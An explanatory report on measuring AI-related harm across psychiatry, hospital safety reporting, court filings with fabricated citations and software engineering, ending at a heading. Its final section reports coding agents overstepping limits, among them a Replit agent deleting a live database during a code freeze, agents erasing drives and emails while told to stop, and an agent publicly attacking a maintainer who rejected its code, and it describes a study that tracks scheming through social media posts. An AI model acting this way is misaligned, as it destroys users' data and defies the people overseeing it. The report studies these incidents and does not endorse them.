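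The association reports a completion rate of 6.3%, but its figure of more than 22,000 psychologists invited would give 5.6%. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) puts the number invited at more than 19,700, which gives 6.3%. Perhaps the smaller figure excludes invitations that never arrived. At either rate, so few people replied that random sampling only partly protects against bias, because psychologists who had seen a worrying case may have been more likely to answer.

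The Society of Digital Psychiatry received 97 survey replies in January and February 2026, from volunteers rather than a random sample. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that 31 of the 93 who answered said yes when asked whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms had been influenced by AI. The published results, however, describe the 31 as having encountered, directly or through a close colleague, someone who used AI for mental health purposes. That description might include someone who had used a chatbot to practise breathing exercises, and two colleagues could both be reporting the same patient. Asked separately how they viewed "AI psychosis", 62% chose the answer that the term was misleading but the problem concerning.

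The New York Times spoke to more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, whose experiences were overwhelmingly negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). One, a Vanderbilt psychologist, had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of the seven may also be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt records, so the two sources cannot be treated as independent. Another, a forensic psychiatrist in California, said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of about 30 people she had evaluated for violent felony charges. Few chatbot users resemble the people in this group, so the rate cannot be generalised to chatbot users as a whole.

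| Source | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association | 1,242 psychologists from a random sample | Own patients developing distorted thinking or delusions | 15% of those whose patients had ongoing chatbot conversations |
| Society of Digital Psychiatry | 97 volunteers | Beliefs or symptoms influenced by AI, or any use for mental health | 33% |
| New York Times | More than 100 clinicians | Any experience, good or bad | No percentage |

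These results do not conflict, because they measure different things. They show that many clinicians have met patients whose problems seem connected to chatbots, but not how many such patients there are. Repeating the surveys would reveal a trend only if the wording and the mix of respondents stayed the same.

### Asking every patient

Several groups now want clinicians to ask routinely about AI use. Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) describes a proposal by Shaddy Saba and William Weeks that therapists ask about it as they would about sleep, diet or alcohol. Saba suggests mentioning that many people now use tools such as ChatGPT for emotional support, then asking whether the patient has tried it. Au Yeung and colleagues propose a fuller "technological history", which covers the products a patient uses, how long and how late at night they use them, whether the patient thinks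 the AI is sentient, and what happens when they stop. They want clinicians to record the answers in a structured form so that researchers can combine them.

In *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) organise similar questions under five headings: AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. They write that no standard approach is yet part of routine psychiatric assessment. Their framework is a guide to interviewing, and they advise clinicians to adjust the depth of the questions to the patient and the time available.

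That flexibility makes sense for treatment but would make counts unreliable. If doctors ask only the patients they already suspect of heavy use, the records will again show more harm whenever suspicion grows. A sentinel site would need to ask every new patient at least one fixed question and record every answer, including "no", which would provide the nil returns that the Danish and Vanderbilt records lack. Recording when chatbot use and symptoms began would also help to identify patients who were ill before they started using chatbots.

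Some patients will answer wrongly or not at all. Loss of insight, where people do not realise they are ill, was much more common in the accounts that relatives and friends sent to the Human Line Project than in first-hand accounts. The 13-year-old girl's conversations were discovered only because her parents took her phone. Sites could therefore ask a relative the same question and, if the patient agrees, read the conversations.

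Introducing a fixed question would probably cause a jump in recorded cases, much as British doctors reported more cases in their first month. The question would also allow a comparison between patients who use chatbots and those who don't, but that comparison has its own selection bias. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 28% of young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had asked chatbots for advice, compared with about 17% of the others. If anxious and depressed patients are especially likely to use chatbots, patients with delusions may seem to use them relatively little, even if they use them more than the general public does.

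Researchers therefore also need to know how many people outside the clinic use chatbots, and estimates vary widely. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England used chatbots for such support. Aquilina cites another large survey of teenagers that found 25%, and McBain and colleagues found 19% among young Americans. Differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap, since more people will have asked a chatbot for advice when sad or angry than would say they use one for mental health support.

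The estimated risk per user depends heavily on which figure is used. If 10 in every 100,000 young people developed chatbot-related delusions, that would be 1 in 270 users with the English figure and about 1 in 1,900 with the American one. A psychiatric network could combine its data with the population survey's only if it asked its patients the same question.

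## Hospitals that use AI, and reports of harm to patients

A hospital that logs every use of its own AI has the exposure denominator that the Danish and Vanderbilt researchers lacked. Counting the harm is difficult, because someone has to notice that an output was wrong, connect it with what happened to the patient, and report it.

### What a hospital knows about its own AI

Staff may not know that an AI shaped a decision. If software moves an urgent scan to near the bottom of a radiologist's queue and the patient deteriorates, the incident report will probably describe a delay, because the radiologist saw only the list. Copying can also hide where an error came from. If an AI scribe writes the wrong dose in a note, a junior doctor copies it into the discharge letter, and the family doctor prescribes from the letter, the error looks like an ordinary human mistake.

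ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, recommends in *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* that hospitals document when AI informs a diagnosis. With such records, an investigator could check whether AI had played a part in an incident without relying on anyone's memory.

A hospital's list of its AI tools may also be incomplete. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* (2026), clinicians may use general chatbots to find treatment options or write notes. If a doctor does this on a personal phone, the hospital's logs won't record it, so the hospital will underestimate how much its clinicians use AI and may overlook a chatbot as the cause of an error.

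### How doctors report suspected drug reactions

Most reporting of AI errors in hospitals follows the model that medicine uses for adverse drug reactions. *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia* describes spontaneous reporting as the main way to monitor newly marketed medicines. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark introduced it in the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and many other countries followed.

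Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Ce que disent l'ANSM et la loi aux médecins* explains that doctors in France should contact the national medicines agency (ANSM) or one of 31 regional centres when they suspect that a drug caused a reaction, even if they are uncertain. Clinical pharmacologists at the centres then fill in missing details and compare the case with similar ones and with the medical literature, according to RFCRPV's *Bulletin Nice Marseille 56* (2022), a newsletter from the centres' network. A single report rarely proves anything, but several similar ones can alert the agency to a danger that the drug's trials were too small to reveal.

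Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to such a system. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed studies that compared the number of reports with the number of reactions found by closer monitoring in hospitals or general practices. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites its main result, that the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94% across 37 studies from 12 countries. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

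If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions. It represents about six if 82% go unreported, and 50 if 98% do. An analyst with 100 reports could therefore defend any estimate from about 560 to 5,000 reactions.

*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* collects some widely varying estimates of how often doctors report the most serious drug reactions.

| Reaction | Cases studied | Share reported |
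|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin detaches, across Canada over six years | 674 | 4% |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 81 | 71.6% |
| Anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, to drugs other than antimicrobials | 80 | 47.5% |

The Canadian and Australian figures are both for severe skin damage, which a doctor would be unlikely to miss. Part of the gap may be due to the choice of site, since a centre that studies its own drug reactions probably reports them better than most. Hospitals that volunteer to report AI errors may also be better than most at reporting them.

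### Why publicity raises the number of reports

When doctors report only a small share of reactions, the number of reports has a lot of room to grow. If they report six of every 100 reactions, reporting six of the other 94 would double the count. If they already reported 90 of every 100, even perfect reporting would raise the count by only 11%.

A public warning can produce such an increase because doctors who read it learn of the cause, remember that they can report it, and recall patients they saw months ago. They also start asking new patients about it. A doctor who has read about paracetamol overdoses on a chatbot's advice will probably ask the next overdose patient about chatbots, but may not ask a patient who has stopped taking a heart medicine. Publicity therefore increases reports of the publicised harm more than reports of new ones.

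Counts of reported harm can rise steeply for several reasons at once. *Why are there deadly drugs?* reports that the number of serious reactions reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grew 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than the number of outpatient prescriptions. Greater use therefore explains only part of the growth. The rest could be due to more dangerous drugs, sicker patients or greater willingness to report, and these causes cannot be separated using the counts alone.

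### What American device reports contain

The FDA also collects reports about medical devices, some of which contain AI, in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, using a dataset of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory machine that identifies bacteria and other microbes. The other, which accounted for more than a quarter of all the reports, is a blood glucose monitor that patients operate themselves at home with a phone app. The four most-reported product types account for only 82% of the reports in the paper's table,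 so its statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% cannot be right.

The two products with the most reports are not necessarily the least safe. Babic and colleagues note that their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and that nobody can compare products without knowing how often people use each one. A remote patient monitor had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. If a device has no reports, users of the database cannot tell whether it is safe or its problems went unreported, because the database collects no nil returns (reports that no incidents occurred).

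The reports also omit much of what an investigator would need. The field for the event's location was empty or uninformative in all 943 reports. The reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13% of device reports in general. Without the location, an analyst cannot link a report to a hospital's records of how often it used the device, even if the hospital has kept them carefully.

The categories can mislead too. Both reports classified as deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but there was no sign in either case that the monitor was responsible. One report classified as an injury concerned a patient whose heart scan analysis had wrongly come back negative, a mistake the manufacturer traced to a human analyst rather than the software. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, by another research team, sorted device problems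 into 27 international categories. One of these covers all software, whether AI or conventional, so a count in that category would not separate bad predictions from program crashes.

Even well-completed forms would miss some of the most important failures, because these do not show up in any single patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The estimate is not necessarily wrong, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But suppose the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease. About 80 should have had it, so the device is badly miscalibrated, yet none of the 70 healthy patients would give a doctor clear grounds for a report.

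The same difficulty arises when a tool works worse for one ethnic group than for another, or when a hospital's patients gradually come to differ from those whose data trained it. A useless tool may also go unreported, because doctors can ignore it. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use a device. A hospital could detect miscalibration itself by comparing a few hundred predictions with what later happened to the patients. It is often better placed to do this than the manufacturer, because it holds the patients' later records.

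The database also covers only products that count as medical devices. This usually excludes general chatbots and AI scribes, which are among the AI tools hospital staff encounter most often.

### ECRI's network and the people who were unsure

ECRI has run a confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 it added a pathway for AI, which ECRI describes in *ECRI Expands Problem Reporting Network*. Anyone who provides care can report a suspected error for free, including one that a colleague caught before it reached a patient. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate every report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a danger, they issue a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

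This arrangement avoids two weaknesses of the FDA's database. Reporters do not have to decide whether a product is legally a device or whether an error could have killed someone, and investigators can ask for missing details while the reporter still remembers them. The feedback may also encourage people to report again. But the network still depends on someone noticing an individual error and choosing to report it.

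ECRI asked 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. Their answers suggest how often people fail to notice such outputs.

| Answer | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 31% | 38 |
| No | 34% | 42 |
| Unsure | 35% | 43 |

The largest group was unsure. Some may have seen an output but been unable to judge whether it was right, and others may not have known which of their hospital's programs contained AI. Safety leaders also hear about many errors only when a colleague reports them, so those who were unsure may suspect that errors are going unreported.

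If everyone who answered yes or no was correct, the true share who had encountered a wrong output is between 31% and 66%. The true share could exceed 66%, because someone who has never checked a scribe's notes against the conversations may have missed errors and honestly answered no. The unsure answers also make trends hard to interpret. If training enabled half of the unsure group to recognise errors they were already encountering, the "yes" share would rise from 31% to about 48% without any change in the AI.

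Nine percent of respondents, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. This figure, like the psychologists' 15%, is a share of respondents, not of errors or patients. It probably also excludes the errors that matter most, because an error is more likely to reach a patient when nobody has recognised it.

ECRI does not say how it chose the 124 people, how many organisations they work for or how many others declined to answer. People worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. The survey suggests that many safety leaders are familiar with wrong outputs and that many others have no way to tell whether such errors occur.

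A hospital could reduce that uncertainty by checking a random sample of outputs. Suppose its scribe covers 50,000 consultations a year, and reviewers compare 200 of the notes with recordings. If six notes contain a serious error, the estimated rate is 3%, or about 1,500 notes a year, with a plausible range of roughly 600 to 3,200. That estimate is imprecise, but it does not depend on doctors noticing the errors. The hospital could also use it to estimate what share of serious errors its ordinary incident reports had captured.

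### French drug reactions after advice from AI

Hospitals also see the results of AI systems they do not run. In November 2026, ANSM warned the public that AI advice about medicines could be dangerous. The agency had counted eight medication incidents in France between 2024 and 2026 in which someone had consulted an AI, one of which led to a hospital stay (What's Up Doc, *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments*, 2026). The incidents included paracetamol overdoses and excessive use of migraine drugs (Jonniaux, *L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA*, 2026).

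Three months earlier, in August, pharmacologists at the regional centres in Toulouse, Lille, Paris, Lyon and Saint-Étienne had brought the problem to their peers' attention in *When generative AI goes off the rails and leads to adverse drug reactions* (Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, 2026). Some of their cases may be among the agency's eight.

The incidents came to light because people reported them to a system that France had built to monitor drugs, and nobody had to write a case definition for AI first. A paracetamol overdose is worth reporting whatever led to it, and a doctor or pharmacologist can find the explanation by asking why the patient took so much. Similarly, staff at the clinics that found the new influenza virus in California in 2009 passed on something unusual they had noticed during other work.

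Harm is also easier to attribute to a chatbot here than in psychiatry. A doctor can compare the dose the patient took with the recommended one, and the conversation may still be on the patient's phone. If the chatbot recommended twice the safe dose and the patient took exactly that, the connection is fairly convincing. The conversation would also show whether the chatbot gave the correct dose and the patient misread it.

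Eight incidents in about three years is nevertheless a very small number for a country in which millions of people use chatbots. Jonniaux notes that the true figure could be much higher. Applying Hazell and Shakir's median would give about 130 incidents, and the middle half of their studies would give a range of about 45 to 400. Even this range may be too low, because the studies measured how often a reaction reached the authorities, but here someone also had to discover that the patient had consulted an AI and write it down. If that happened in half of the reported cases, the estimate of 130 would double.

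This system probably has more trouble detecting harm caused by not taking a medicine. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking a blood thinner and the person has a stroke, hospital staff may record the stroke and never ask about the chatbot. A system designed to find drug reactions will tend to find cases where AI advice led people to take too much of a drug.

The November warning will probably bring in more reports, even if chatbots' advice has not worsened. As a partial check, ANSM could record the date of each incident as well as the date of the report. If many of the new reports concerned incidents from before the warning, better recognition would explain at least part of the increase.

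### Hospitals that are likely to report and hospitals that are missing

To report an error, a hospital needs staff with time to investigate it and managers who will not punish them for revealing it. Most of ECRI's respondents worked in safety, quality, risk or compliance, so hospitals with such departments are probably overrepresented among those that report. These are likely to include large teaching hospitals. In France, the five centres behind the August paper belong to or work with major city hospitals, and a doctor who knows a pharmacologist working nearby may find it easier to report a suspicion.

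Small and rural hospitals are more likely to be missing from the reports. They may buy the same AI scribe as a teaching hospital but have nobody who checks its notes. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* introduces its list of the ten main patient safety concerns for 2026, which includes failures to recognise and report harm, a culture of blame and persistent staff shortages. Each of these could keep a hospital from reporting harm and also make an AI error more likely to reach a patient. The hospitals with the most harm might therefore send the fewest reports.

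Confidentiality makes it less risky for a hospital to report on something it bought, which may be why ECRI offers it. But outsiders then cannot see which hospitals have reported, so they cannot work out which kinds of hospital are missing.

ECRI could investigate the hospitals that use AI but have not sent it a report. In its annual survey of hospital information technology, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks named hospitals whether and how they use AI. If the association shared the answers, ECRI could see whether the hospitals that had not reported were smaller, poorer or more rural than those that had. It could then ask some of them to check a sample of their AI's outputs. Hospitals too short of staff to report errors may not return the survey either, so ECRI would also have to approach some that had done neither.

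## Courts and fabricated legal citations

About a third of the people ECRI surveyed did not know whether they had seen a wrong AI output. A fabricated legal citation is easier to recognise, because anyone with a good legal database can look up the case. Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments. A language model drafting a brief (a written argument to a court) sometimes invents a decision, or a quotation from a real one, and a lawyer or litigant files the brief without checking. Opponents and judges then waste time searching for the invented material, and the client may suffer for the mistake.

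The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, summarises it in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

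### From a brief to a public database

If the person filing a brief does not check the citations, the opposing lawyers, the judge and the judge's clerks have to. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often find the fabricated citations, though judges sometimes do. In one Texas brief, the only real case was one the other side had supplied.

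The judge may then describe the incident in a ruling. Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*, a digest of press reports from November 2025, describes lawyers who set up alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases" and pass on the rulings they find. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin, who started his database in April 2025, relies on such referrals, his own searches and automated tools.

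Charlotin's case definition requires a court to discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and to find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated (AI-invented) material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. An entry need not involve a punishment, and many courts only issue a warning.

The database grew from 149 decisions in June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, 2025) to 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November. Part of this growth came from Charlotin finding older decisions. Counts by year of decision partly avoid that problem, and they also rise steeply. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found 4 American decisions about lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that date.

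Of the 2,184 decisions in that download, 1,492 (68%) were American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American decisions (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The American share is probably inflated, because Charlotin finds US court records easier to search than those of other countries.

National counts use other definitions. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which includes suspected cases, reached 100 on 28 October 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, as of 26 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau's count also includes undisclosed AI use and AI-written witness statements. In Canada, Macintosh Zheng's *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (2026) counted 111 decisions as of 17 March 2026.

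### An apparent decline in 2026

Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 decisions in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Delay in finding decisions may explain some of the fall from the second quarter to the third, which was only 59 decisions. Subtracting the later quarters from the November total leaves 1,406 decisions up to the end of March. If courts issued the second quarter's 435 decisions at an even pace, they had issued about 225 of them by 17 May, bringing the total to roughly 1,630. The database held 1,455 that day, so Charlotin had yet to find about 175. He may still find another 59 from the third quarter.

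The evidence on whether models have improved is mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The fabricated share fell from around 25% in early versions to 1.2% in a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.6% in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer versions also put more citations in each document, which creates more chances for a fake to appear. The experiment did not include the models that lawyers used for most of 2026, so Charlotin could still be right about the recent decline.

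### What court records make possible, and what they miss

Briefs stay on file, so a researcher can check their citations years later without asking the lawyer. Courts also keep lists of filings, which provide the exposure denominator (the number of filings in which a fabricated citation could have appeared). Many of these records are public. A hospital that wants to check its AI scribe, by contrast, needs recordings of the consultations, which it may not have kept.

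A rate of harm is useful only if the count of harms is reasonably complete. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented cases with all the court cases filed since January 2023 and concludes that hallucinations are extremely rare. That comparison assumes that every unchecked brief is free of fabricated citations. Charlotin told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right, but his database cannot show it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the known cases are only those in which someone was caught and a court reported it.

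Many briefs never reach the point where a court records a fabricated citation. If the parties settle early, perhaps nobody looks up the citations. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) notes that in many debt cases the defendant never appears, so the creditor wins by default and no opposing lawyer reads the filing. A judge who notices a fake may ignore it, or mention it at a hearing and write nothing down. Contracts and private legal advice may contain the same errors, but a judge sees them only if they lead to a dispute.

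Many more cases are missed because the rulings go unpublished. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025), state trial court rulings rarely reach Westlaw, one of the two main commercial databases of American law. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library compared three lists of American decisions.

| | Federal courts | State courts | Total |
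|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

Charlotin's and Westlaw's lists have similar numbers of federal decisions, but Charlotin's has more than twice as many state decisions. State courts still account for only a third of his American entries, although they handle over 90% of civil litigation.

Capture-recapture could estimate how many rulings are missing from all three lists, but not how many fake citations are in briefs that nobody checked, because each list includes only fakes that a judge has written about.

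### Why so many entries involve people without lawyers

People representing themselves make up 59% of the American entries but a much smaller share of federal litigants. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year involved someone without a lawyer, up from a long-run average of about 11%. The comparison is rough, because the paper's figure excludes cases brought by prisoners and the database includes state courts, where self-representation is more common.

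Some of the difference is probably real. Liu and colleagues note that people without lawyers usually cannot search commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. But fake citations in these people's filings may also be easier to catch, because their opponents often have lawyers with the resources and incentive to check, and judges already look more closely at such cases. A lawyer who discovers a fake citation in their own brief may know how to withdraw it before the judge rules.

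Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawyers and people without lawyers file fabricated citations equally often, but in their written decisions, courts mention 60% of the briefs with fakes from people without lawyers and 10% of those from lawyers.

| | Without a lawyer | With a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs filed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Briefs with a fabricated citation (2%) | 20 | 60 |
| Described in a published ruling | 12 | 6 |

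People without lawyers would file a quarter of the briefs and account for two-thirds of the database. The database could also overrepresent lawyers, because judges may write at length about a lawyer they intend to punish but disregard a bad citation from someone with no legal training without comment.

Differences between law firms are equally hard to interpret. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, using database entries downloaded on 9 October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public bodies involved, 90% were solo practices or firms of up to 25 lawyers. Large firms may check their briefs more carefully, or small firms may file most of the briefs in the kinds of court that appear in the database.

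### How a random audit would work

A court could estimate the true rate of fabricated citations by auditing a random sample of all briefs filed in a year. Auditors would look up every citation in the sample, and a lawyer would examine any they could not find.

Suppose a court receives 100,000 briefs a year, and auditors find fabricated citations in 20 of a sample of 2,000. An estimated 1% of briefs, or about 1,000 a year, then contain fabricated citations, with a plausible range of roughly 600 to 1,500. If the public database contains 30 such briefs from that court for the same year, its reporting completeness is about 3%, so each entry represents about 33 briefs. Researchers can use the audit to calibrate the database, much as they used household surveys to calibrate HIV figures from antenatal clinics.

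The sample has to be large because fabricated citations are rare. If 1% of briefs contained one, auditors who checked only 300 briefs would have about a 5% chance of finding none.

Auditors should also calculate separate results for lawyers and for people without lawyers. In the table's example, an audit would find a rate of 2% in both groups. But each entry for a person without a lawyer would represent about 1.7 briefs, while each entry for a lawyer would represent 10, so a single multiplier would become wrong if the mix of entries changed. The court would need to repeat the audit every few years anyway, as judges and opposing lawyers became more or less alert to fakes.

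Some wrong citations have nothing to do with AI. Courtready.ca, a legal research company, ran an automated check of nearly 2,500 Canadian rulings and found 38, about 1.5%, in which the name of a cited case did not match its reference number (Mach, 2026, *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*). These were judges' rulings rather than litigants' briefs, and the company's co-founder worried that readers would mistake innocent errors for misuse of AI. An audit of briefs could allow for ordinary mistakes by running the same check on a sample from before ChatGPT's release.

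Auditors also need a reliable source to check citations against. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as an example, and both Westlaw and Lexis added its text to their databases. They removed it within days, but until then someone who looked up the fake decision could have found it.

### Automated checks and the audits so far

Software could do much of the searching. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a free program that takes about eight minutes per document, so 2,000 briefs would take one computer about 11 days. Its developers tested it on 26 filings known to contain false citations. Filevine, a legal software company, tested its own product on 68 filings that courts had criticised. Neither test can show how common false citations are, because every filing had a known problem.

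Liu and colleagues tested how well AI models detect both errors that researchers had inserted into excerpts from real briefs and false case summaries that other models had written. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Wholly invented cases were much easier to find. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, which presents an earlier version of the results, reports that GPT-5 caught all of them.

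False alarms are a bigger problem in an audit than in a test, because most real briefs contain no fakes. Suppose a program catches 17 of the 20 briefs with fakes in the sample of 2,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,980. It would flag 116 briefs, of which 99 would contain no fakes. An auditor who trusted the program would report a rate of 5.8% instead of 1%. Many false alarms arise because free databases are incomplete. Of 132 genuine citations missing from one such database, CourtListener, GPT-5 flagged 25% as fabricated and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 66%. Lawyers would therefore have to check every flagged brief, and a random sample of the others to estimate how many fakes the program had missed.

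Nobody appears to have published an audit of randomly chosen briefs for fabricated citations. Researchers have instead estimated how many filings contain AI-written text, which measures exposure rather than harm. Shah and Levy ran a detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The share with AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Because use has grown so much, courts could see more fabricated citations even if each use had become less likely to produce one.

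Such estimates depend heavily on the detector. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that detectors disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period, so false alarms were probably rare in their sample, but it could have missed many edited documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings.

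The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database because AI had almost certainly helped write those filings. They estimated that more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints they examined showed signs of AI drafting. But people who file invented cases have probably edited the AI's text less than most users, so detectors calibrated on their filings may miss filings by users who are more careful.

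An audit of court files for a different problem shows that the approach is practical. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 debt cases that creditors had won by default in Los Angeles. The court should not have granted the judgment in 4% of them, and it should have awarded less in another 10%. With help from an AI system that pointed them to the relevant documents, reviewers made up to 62% fewer errors and worked up to 34% faster on the requirements that involved the most searching.

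## Software engineers and AI agents that act against instructions

Like courts, software engineers keep lasting records. They have logs of what an AI agent has done, and they often read them the same day. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with more than 1,200 records on business executives during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) cites this as a failure that first became known through X (formerly Twitter), where the attention forced Replit to update its agent.

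Engineers are often the first to see agents act against instructions. They adopted agents early and let them edit files, run programs and change live systems, so a mistake can do real damage. They can also compare an agent's summary of its work with logs of what it did. Unlike a psychiatrist, an engineer usually sets the task, discovers the damage and has access to the whole exchange.

Many engineers post what they find on X, which has become an unplanned reporting network. Shaffer Shane and his co-authors at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London built a system to search these posts. According to Common Dreams, they compare this monitoring to the way governments track disease outbreaks. Their paper also compares it to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report suspected drug reactions. That comparison is closer, because X and Yellow Card both rely on spontaneous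 reports, and neither has fixed reporting sites or collects reports of zero cases.

### From three million posts to 698 incidents

The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the user or developer wants. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned or covert but not both, so it includes an agent that openly ignores an order to stop.

The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap AI model discarded the 94.6% that seemed irrelevant, leaving 183,420. The paper calls these transcripts, but a post could pass both steps with an image of something other than a transcript.

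A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from zero to nine for the strength of its evidence. To score at least five, a post had to include a screenshot or transcript, and misaligned or covert behaviour had to be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. It had instructions to give low scores to jokes, advertisements and cases where the user had provoked the behaviour. 895 posts scored five or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

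Most of the evidence was moderate. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored five, 152 scored six, 29 scored seven and one scored eight. In the highest-scoring case, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained nothing that called for this.

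Most of the harm was minor or reversible, because engineers can often restore lost work from backups. But one agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' submissions, and another, asked to clear a cache of temporary files, erased a whole drive, including years of photographs.

To test the scoring, two experts and nine AI models rated 52 posts. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their consensus. But the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include clear examples of the target behaviours. In the real data, only 895 posts, about one in 200, reached the threshold. If the model wrongly passed 0.2% of the posts that should have fallen below it, about 365 of the 895 would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that low. Experts could estimate the number of mistakes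 by reading a random sample of the 895.

Removing duplicates was also difficult. The researchers correctly merged 112 posts about an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop into one incident. However, Replit's database deletion appears twice among the 698, because they treated a post from October and another from December as separate events. Two further entries describe the same later case, in which Replit's agent wiped a codebase, and a fifth is a round-up of failures by several companies' agents.

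These errors probably change the total very little, but they show that the count uses the date of the post rather than the date of the event. The July deletion happened outside the study period but is included in the first month's count.

### Whether agents are misbehaving more often

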